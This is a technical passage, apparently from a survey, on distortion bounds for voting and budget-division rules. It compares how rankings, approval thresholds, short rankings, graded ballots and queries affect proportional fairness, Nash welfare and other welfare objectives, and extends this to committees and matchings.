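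The proof adapts Bhaskar and colleagues' argument for total welfare. Suppose m − 1 voters all rank z in position r, and the other alternatives rotate through the remaining positions. Let w_r be the probability that the rule elects a random voter's rth choice. A strategyproof rule may also hold votes between random pairs of alternatives, which add at most 2/m to z's probability of winning. The r − 1 alternatives that a voter ranks above z together win with probability at most about r/m. If each voter approves their top r alternatives, electing z would give every voter a utility of 1, but the rule gives each voter an expected utility of at most about w_r + (r + 2)/m.

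To have proportional fairness α, the rule therefore needs

w_r ≥ 1/α − (r + 2)/m

for every r, since it must choose its weights before the ballots arrive. Adding up this requirement over the first m/α positions gives a total of about m/(2α²). The weights add up to 1, so α is at least about √(m/2) for large m. All voters lose by the same factor in this election, so the bound also applies to Nash welfare. With 10,000 alternatives, a strategyproof rule has proportional fairness of at least 69, while the fairest lottery has at most 14.

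A rule that may use all the ballots together could give z most of the probability because everyone ranks z in the same position. Voters could also exploit that freedom by misreporting their rankings.

### Why rankings serve fairness better than total welfare

| Objective | Best growth from rankings | Best guarantee for 100 alternatives | Best growth if strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | Θ(log m) | between 3.5 and 8.8 | between √m and √(m log m) |
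| Nash welfare | Θ(log m) | between 3.5 and 8.8 | between √m and √(m log m) |
| Total welfare, unit-sum | Θ(√m) | between 5 and 20 | Θ(√(m log m)) |
| Egalitarian welfare, unit-sum | Θ(m) | between 33 and 100 | Θ(m) |

A ranking does not show how much a voter has at stake compared with other voters, or where on the ballot the voter's utility drops. Total welfare depends on both. Proportional fairness and Nash welfare are scale invariant, so only the position of the drop matters for them. Not knowing that position increases distortion by a factor of order log m, where m is the number of candidates.

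The election behind the √m bound for total welfare shows how that measure differs from proportional fairness. In it, √m alternatives share the first places equally, and only the supporters of one of them, z, care about the outcome. Random dictatorship picks z with probability 1/√m, so it loses a factor of about √m/2 in total welfare. Proportional fairness instead averages the factors by which voters would gain if z were chosen for certain. That factor is √m for z's supporters, but they are only a 1/√m share of the electorate, so they add 1 to the average. The factor is 1 for the indifferent voters, so the average is below 2 for any m.

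Egalitarian welfare fails for a different reason, because a single small group can determine it. In the election with the common second choice c, a lottery can give c probability 1/2 and split the rest equally among the first choices. The supporters of z may then get only 1/(2(m − 1)) of what they could have, which is very bad for the worst-off voter. But they make up only 1/(m − 1) of the electorate, so they add at most 2 to the average ratio. Every other voter ranks c above z, so their ratio is at most 2. The proportional fairness of this lottery is therefore below 4, however many alternatives there are.

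Fairness objectives have better guarantees partly because they take less into account. Under proportional fairness, a voter whose home depends on the decision has the same influence as one who barely cares, if their utilities are in the same proportions. An organiser who wants intense needs to outweigh mild preferences has to use total welfare, and then either accept its √m loss or use a ballot that measures intensity.

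## Which fairness objectives are unstudied for approval and other cardinal ballots?

Researchers have proved fairness bounds for rankings, but almost none for ballots that carry partial information about strength of preference. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues suggested studying fairness for these formats as future work. Preprint searches in early December 2026 for fairness results on threshold approvals, short rankings, queries and intensity marks found no follow-up. The searches did not separately cover ballots limited to a fixed number of bits.

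Short arguments can fill much of the gap. The grid shows the best possible growth of the loss for lotteries under unit-sum utilities, except in the second row, where utilities are 0 or 1. Bounds marked with an asterisk follow from the arguments below and have apparently not been published.

| Ballot | Total welfare | Nash welfare, proportional fairness, core | Worst-off voter | Other p-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
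| Honest scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals, 0/1 utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full ranking | Θ(√m) | Θ(log m) | Θ(m) | none found |
| One fixed threshold | Θ(√m) | Θ(√m)* | Θ(√m)* | Θ(√m)* |
| One random threshold | between log m/log log m and log m | O(log² m)* | none found | none found |
| First t places | Θ(max(√m, m/t)) | Θ(max(log m, m/t))* | Θ(m)* | none found |
| Ranking plus O(log² m) queries | constant | at most 3* | at most 3* | at most 3* |
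| Ranking with optional intensity marks | Θ(√m) | Θ(log m)* | Θ(m)* | none found |
| Any ballot of b bits, b at most m | about (m/b)^(1/3) | at most about m/b* | none found | none found |

The last row omits logarithmic factors, and its figure for total welfare requires a question drawn at random. With a fixed question, that loss is about m/b. The last column covers the family of p-mean welfare objectives. The p-mean raises each voter's utility to the power p, averages the results over the voters and takes the pth root. With p = 1 it is average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as total welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off voter. If half of the voters get 0.9 and half get 0.1, the p-mean is 0.5 for p = 1, 0.3 for Nash welfare, 0.18 for p = −1 and 0.1 in the egalitarian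 limit.

*Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) notes that maximising a p-mean is equivalent to maximising the sum of the pth powers of the voters' utilities when p is between 0 and 1, and to minimising that sum when p is negative.

### Ballots that reveal the utilities

With honest scores on the right scale, the organiser knows every voter's utilities and can choose the best lottery for any objective. Proportional fairness doesn't need a common scale, because the lottery y with the highest Nash welfare always has proportional fairness 1. Moving a small share ε of the probability from y to an alternative a changes the logarithm of voter i's utility by about ε × (u_i(a)/u_i(y) − 1). The ratios u_i(a)/u_i(y) therefore can't average more than 1, since the sum of the logarithms would then rise and y would not have the highest Nash welfare.

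Approval ballots also reveal everything if utilities are 0 or 1. Economists call the problem of dividing a budget on this basis fair mixing. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, give an example with seven voters. Two approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The Nash lottery gives a probability 2/3, b 1/12 and c 1/4, so the four types of voter get 2/3, 3/4, 1/3 and 1/4. For alternative a, the average ratio is

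(2 × 3/2 + 3 × 4/3)/7 = 1,

and it is 1 for b and c too.

The Nash lottery also satisfies average fair share, which requires that if all members of a group approve the same alternative, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate. The five voters who approve a are 71.4 per cent of the electorate, and their average utility is 0.717. According to *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024), any lottery in the α-core comes within a factor of 2α of average fair share, so a bound on proportional fairness also limits the loss on this standard.

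However, voters can gain by lying. If the voter who approves b and c claims to approve only b, the Nash lottery changes to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and that voter's true utility rises from 1/3 to 3/7. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2021 that no strategyproof rule for approval ballots can both guarantee every voter some utility and always avoid outcomes that are worse for some voters and better for none.

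Aziz and colleagues therefore measure how much a voter can gain by lying. Under the Nash rule, a lie can at most double a voter's utility, and no rule with average fair share has a lower limit. The limit also holds if voters submit scores. In simulations, voters could manipulate the Nash rule in almost every election, but they never gained much. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off voter is far more vulnerable, since a lie can multiply a voter's utility by a factor of order m.

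The second row of the grid depends on the assumption that an approved alternative is worth 1 to a voter and any other 0. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) points out that people typically assume instead that voters in participatory budgeting value an approved project at its cost. If voters have graded utilities and choose their own cut-offs, their ballots don't reveal those utilities, and the guarantees no longer hold.

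### A few grades per alternative

Honest scores need not be precise. For example, suppose m is a power of 2 and each voter divides their utilities by the highest one, rounds each result up to a power of 2, and reports 1/m for any result at or below 1/m. A voter with utilities of 40, 30, 22, 15, 12, 8, 3 and 1 would report 1, 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

The organiser finds the lottery y with the highest Nash welfare according to these reports. With probability 2/3 the rule follows y, and otherwise it picks an alternative uniformly at random. The proportional fairness of the resulting lottery x is at most 3:

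1. Write v_i for voter i's true utilities on the scale where the favourite is worth 1, and h_i for the reported ones. A report never understates the truth, and it overstates it by less than a factor of 2 unless it is the lowest grade.
2. Let H be the part of h_i(y) that comes from alternatives above the lowest grade. Following y is worth at least H/2 to the voter. The uniform lottery is worth at least 1/m, because it elects the voter's favourite that often.
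3. The voter therefore gets at least 2/3 × H/2 + 1/3 × 1/m = (H + 1/m)/3.
4. The lowest grade adds at most 1/m to h_i(y), so h_i(y) is at most H + 1/m, and v_i(x) is at least h_i(y)/3.
5. For any alternative a, the ratio v_i(a)/v_i(x) is therefore at most 3 × h_i(a)/h_i(y). Since y has proportional fairness 1 for the reports, the average over voters is at most 3.

So x is also in the 3-core and has Nash distortion of at most 3. The voters don't need a common scale, because each compares the alternatives only with their own favourite.

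Under unit-sum utilities, voters can round the utilities themselves, and step 4 still holds because the uniform lottery is worth exactly 1/m to everyone. The organiser can choose y to maximise any welfare measure that never falls when a voter gains and that doubles when everyone's utility doubles. The reports never understate the best achievable welfare, and x has at least a third of y's reported welfare, so the distortion is at most 3 for total welfare, the worst-off voter's utility and every p-mean. When p is at most 1, the p-mean is concave in the lottery's probabilities, so standard software can find y.

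Neither bound appears to have been published. Latifian and colleagues use similar steps for total welfare, but their analysis always adds utilities over voters, so it does not cover fairness between voters.

The ballot has log₂ m + 1 grades, so it takes about log log m bits per alternative. If m is not a power of 2, the lowest grade can start at the next power of 2 below 1/m, and the bound of 3 still holds with a suitable mix. With 100 alternatives, the ballot has eight grades and is shorter than a ranking, yet no rule that uses rankings can guarantee proportional fairness below 3.5.

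Finer grades bring the bound closer to 1. If each grade spans a factor of 1.05 and the lowest ends at 0.05/m, a suitable mix gives a bound of 1.1. For 100 alternatives, that takes about 160 grades, more than most voters could use accurately.

### One threshold

The distortion bound is larger for coarser ballots. Suppose each grade spans a factor of δ and the lowest covers everything below δ/m. If the rule follows y half of the time, the same steps give a bound of 2δ. With t thresholds, δ can be m^(1/(t+1)), so a single threshold at 1/√m gives distortion of at most 2√m for every objective in the grid. In that case, the organiser treats an approved alternative as worth 1 to the voter and any other as worth 1/√m.

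No other fixed threshold has a better growth rate. In the two elections that Benadè and colleagues use against fixed thresholds, all voters have the same utilities, so each gets the same share of what they could have had. Total welfare, Nash welfare, the worst-off voter's utility and every p-mean therefore fall by the same factor. Proportional fairness equals that factor, and the core bound is no better because the whole electorate can object together. The loss is at least √m/4 in each case.

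For total welfare, approval ballots with one utility threshold do as well as rankings when the rule may use a lottery. For the worst-off voter they do much better, with a loss of order √m against m for rankings, because a ranking can't show that a voter depends on a single alternative. For proportional fairness they do much worse, with a loss of order √m against log m for rankings, because one threshold usually misses the point where a voter's utility drops.

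An absolute threshold is also a poor fit for objectives that ignore scale. Multiplying all of a voter's utilities by the same number leaves proportional fairness unchanged but can change which alternatives the voter approves. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and the threshold is 0.1. A voter who values five alternatives at 0.2 each approves all five, while a voter who values 20 alternatives at 0.05 each approves none. Either voter would get zero utility if none of their favourites got any probability, and proportional fairness weighs these losses equally. But the rule can protect the second voter only through the half of the probability that it spreads uniformly over all alternatives.

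Without unit-sum utilities, everyone's ballot may be blank, and the loss can then be a factor of m, as with no ballots at all.

Stating the threshold as a share of the voter's favourite solves the problem of scale. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023), which studies preferences based on distances, also argues that such relative thresholds are easier for voters, because they only have to compare alternatives and don't have to come up with numbers. With a relative threshold of 1/√m, proportional fairness is at most 2√m for any utilities. But it is still at least √m/4 in the worst case for every threshold τ:

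- If τ is at most 1/√m, all voters may approve everything although one alternative is worth 1 to everybody and the rest only τ.
- If τ is higher, the voters may form m/2 equal groups that each approve a different alternative, with the other m/2 alternatives approved by nobody. Any lottery gives some unapproved z a probability of at most 2/m. All voters may value z at almost τ and, apart from their own favourite, nothing else. Their average utility is then at most 2(1 + τ)/m, while electing z would give everyone almost τ.

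A random threshold, which greatly helps total welfare, also makes proportional fairness grow more slowly with the number of alternatives, m. The organiser can draw a relative threshold from 1/2, 1/4, ..., 1/m and, half of the time, use the Nash lottery for the resulting approvals. If we group voters by how much they value alternative a, the draw matches a given group with probability 1/log m, so each group adds at most 4 log m to the average ratio. There are log m groups, and voters who value a below 1/m add at most 2, so proportional fairness is at most 4 log² m + 2. This beats the bound for a fixed threshold only when there are more than about 500,000 alternatives. The bound also applies to the average over all draws, so a city that divides its budget after a single draw has no such guarantee.

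### Short rankings, marks and queries

If voters rank only their first t alternatives, total welfare stops improving once t reaches about √m, but fairness keeps improving for much longer. In the earlier election, an equal share of the voters lists each of m/t blocks of alternatives, and any lottery gives some alternative z a probability of at most 1/m. All voters may value z as much as each alternative they listed and the rest at 0. The average voter then gets at most (t + 1)/m of what electing z would provide, so the loss in proportional fairness is at least a factor of m/(t + 1).

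The game argument for full rankings also gives an upper bound when voters list only t alternatives. A voter values an unlisted alternative no more than any listed one, and the organiser's reply in that argument gives the listed alternatives, plus any one other, a total probability of at least (t + 1)/(2m). Unlisted alternatives therefore add at most 2m/(t + 1) to the bound of 2(1 + ln 2m). The smallest achievable loss grows as log m or m/t, whichever is larger, so voters must rank about m/log m alternatives for the loss to be of the same order as with full rankings.

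The next table gives the range in which the best guarantee lies for 100 alternatives under unit-sum utilities.

| Ballot | Proportional fairness | Worst-off voter |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 3.5 to 8.8 | 33 to 100 |
| First ten places | 9.1 to 31 | 33 to 100 |
| One fixed threshold | 3 to 20 | 3 to 20 |
| Three fixed thresholds | at most 6.4 | at most 6.4 |
| Eight grades | at most 3 | at most 3 |

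Ranking t places takes about t log m bits. With such a ballot, b bits are enough to achieve proportional fairness of about m/b, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as b is at most m. It is unknown whether a different ballot of the same length could do better. For the worst-off voter, there seems to be no known bound for ballots shorter than m bits.

Optional intensity marks leave the worst cases for rankings unchanged here too. What compulsory marks achieve for fairness is an open question.

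Queries help much more. The binary searches that Amanatidis and colleagues introduced for total welfare turn a ranking into the grades used above. With 100 alternatives, each voter answers at most 49 comparison questions or draws seven lines on the ballot, and proportional fairness is at most 3. If voters also state their favourite's value in a common unit, the bound of 3 extends to total welfare, the worst-off voter's utility and every p-mean, without assuming unit-sum utilities.

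*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) approaches Nash welfare differently, in the model where a voter's utility is a weighted sum of an alternative's features. Maximising Nash welfare means maximising the average logarithm of voters' utilities. A polynomial of degree k can closely approximate the logarithm on a known range of positive numbers. Its average over voters depends only on the first k moments of their weights, which are the averages of the weights, of products of two weights, and so on up to products of k weights. The organiser can therefore estimate Nash welfare without knowing any voter's full list of weights, and the error falls exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

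### Groups, committees and matchings

In the spatial model, where a voter's cost is the distance to the winner, a guarantee for total distance also gives one for the worst-off voter. If a candidate's total distance from the voters is at most α times the lowest possible, its distance from the farthest voter is at most α + 2 times the lowest possible (Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy 2018, cited in Hastings and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences*).

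To see why, let w be the winner, o the candidate whose farthest voter is nearest, and D the distance from o to that voter. The average distance from voters to o is at most D, so the average distance to w is at most αD. By the triangle inequality, w and o are at most (α + 1)D apart. Every voter is within D of o, and therefore within (α + 2)D of w.

The proof doesn't depend on the ballot. Plurality Veto, with α = 3, guarantees a factor of 5 for the worst-off voter, and approval voting guided by a poll, with α of about 4.24, guarantees 6.24. In this model, for every format with a constant bound on total distance, the bound on fairness to individuals is larger by at most a constant.

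Fairness between groups is different, because even exact distances may not be enough to identify the fairest winner. In *Metric Distortion under Group-Fair Objectives*, Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues (2024) consider an organiser who wants to minimise the average distance within the worst-off group but does not know who belongs to which group. Suppose candidate a is at point 1 on a line and b is at 3, with ten voters at 0, 90 at 2 and ten at 4. The positions are symmetric, so assume a wins. The ten voters at 4 may form one group, which is 3 away from a and only 1 from b. Each of the other ten groups may have one voter at 0 and nine at 2, with an average distance of 1 from a and 1.2 from b. The worst-off group's average distance is then 3, which is 2.5 times the 1.2 it would be if b won.

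In larger elections of this kind, the factor approaches 3, which is the best possible guarantee with exact distances. The best possible guarantee with rankings is 5. More informative ballots therefore remove only part of the loss, and the organiser needs to ask about group membership to remove the rest.

Cardinal information matters more when electing a committee. Suppose the organiser wants to minimise the largest distance from any voter to the nearest committee member. For committees of three or more, no rule that uses only rankings has bounded distortion. *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (Gadekar, Gionis and colleagues, 2025) adds quotas for demographic groups to this problem and lets the organiser ask for some exact distances. It assumes that the candidates are the voters themselves.

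The method first picks k members who are close to everyone, ignoring the quotas. It then replaces each of them with a nearby person from a group that still needs a seat. The rankings already show who in each group is nearest to a given member, so the organiser only has to ask how far away that person is. About 2k² questions give a distortion of 3, and on the order of k log² k questions give a distortion of 5. Neither question count depends on the size of the electorate.

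Results for proportional committees and budgets usually assume that the organiser knows the voters' utilities. Many approaches are designed to provide extended justified representation, which requires that if a group is large enough to deserve a set of candidates and agrees on their value, at least one member gets that much utility from the outcome. Skowron considers elections with arbitrary restrictions on which sets can win, such as gender quotas or separate budgets. Earlier rules for this setting worked only with approval ballots, but Skowron's accept scores. Voters receive virtual money at a steady rate and pool it to buy candidates, and each voter limits what they pay per unit of utility.

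Nash welfare is a less reliable guide to fairness for lotteries over committees than for dividing a budget without funding caps. *Maximum Flow is Fair* (2024) shows that the Nash outcome can fall outside the core when no candidate can take more than one seat. In its counterexample, the Nash outcome is more equal than the outcomes that satisfy a related fairness standard. Nash welfare and the core can therefore conflict even with complete information, and a bound on Nash distortion would not imply one for the core.

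The link between total distance and the farthest person's distance that holds for a single winner fails when people are matched with items. Hastings and Ramakrishnan show that a matching can be near-optimal for total distance but n/2 times worse for the farthest person's distance, where n is the number of people. They analyse a method that merges clusters of people when their representatives want the same items and lets the larger cluster's representative decide for both. With rankings alone, its distortion is O(n²) for total distance but only O(n^1.58) for the farthest person's distance. No method can guarantee less than 7 for the latter, which does not rule out a constant guarantee.

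When indivisible goods are divided, fairness is usually measured by envy. *Approximate-EFX Allocations with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2026) supplements rankings with a few queries about people's values. It finds nearly optimal trade-offs between the number of queries and a limit on how much one person can envy another after any single item is removed from the other's bundle. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) starts from scores that may each be wrong by up to a fixed amount. It shows that, in the worst case, no deterministic method guarantees less envy than letting people take turns receiving the remaining item with their highest reported score.
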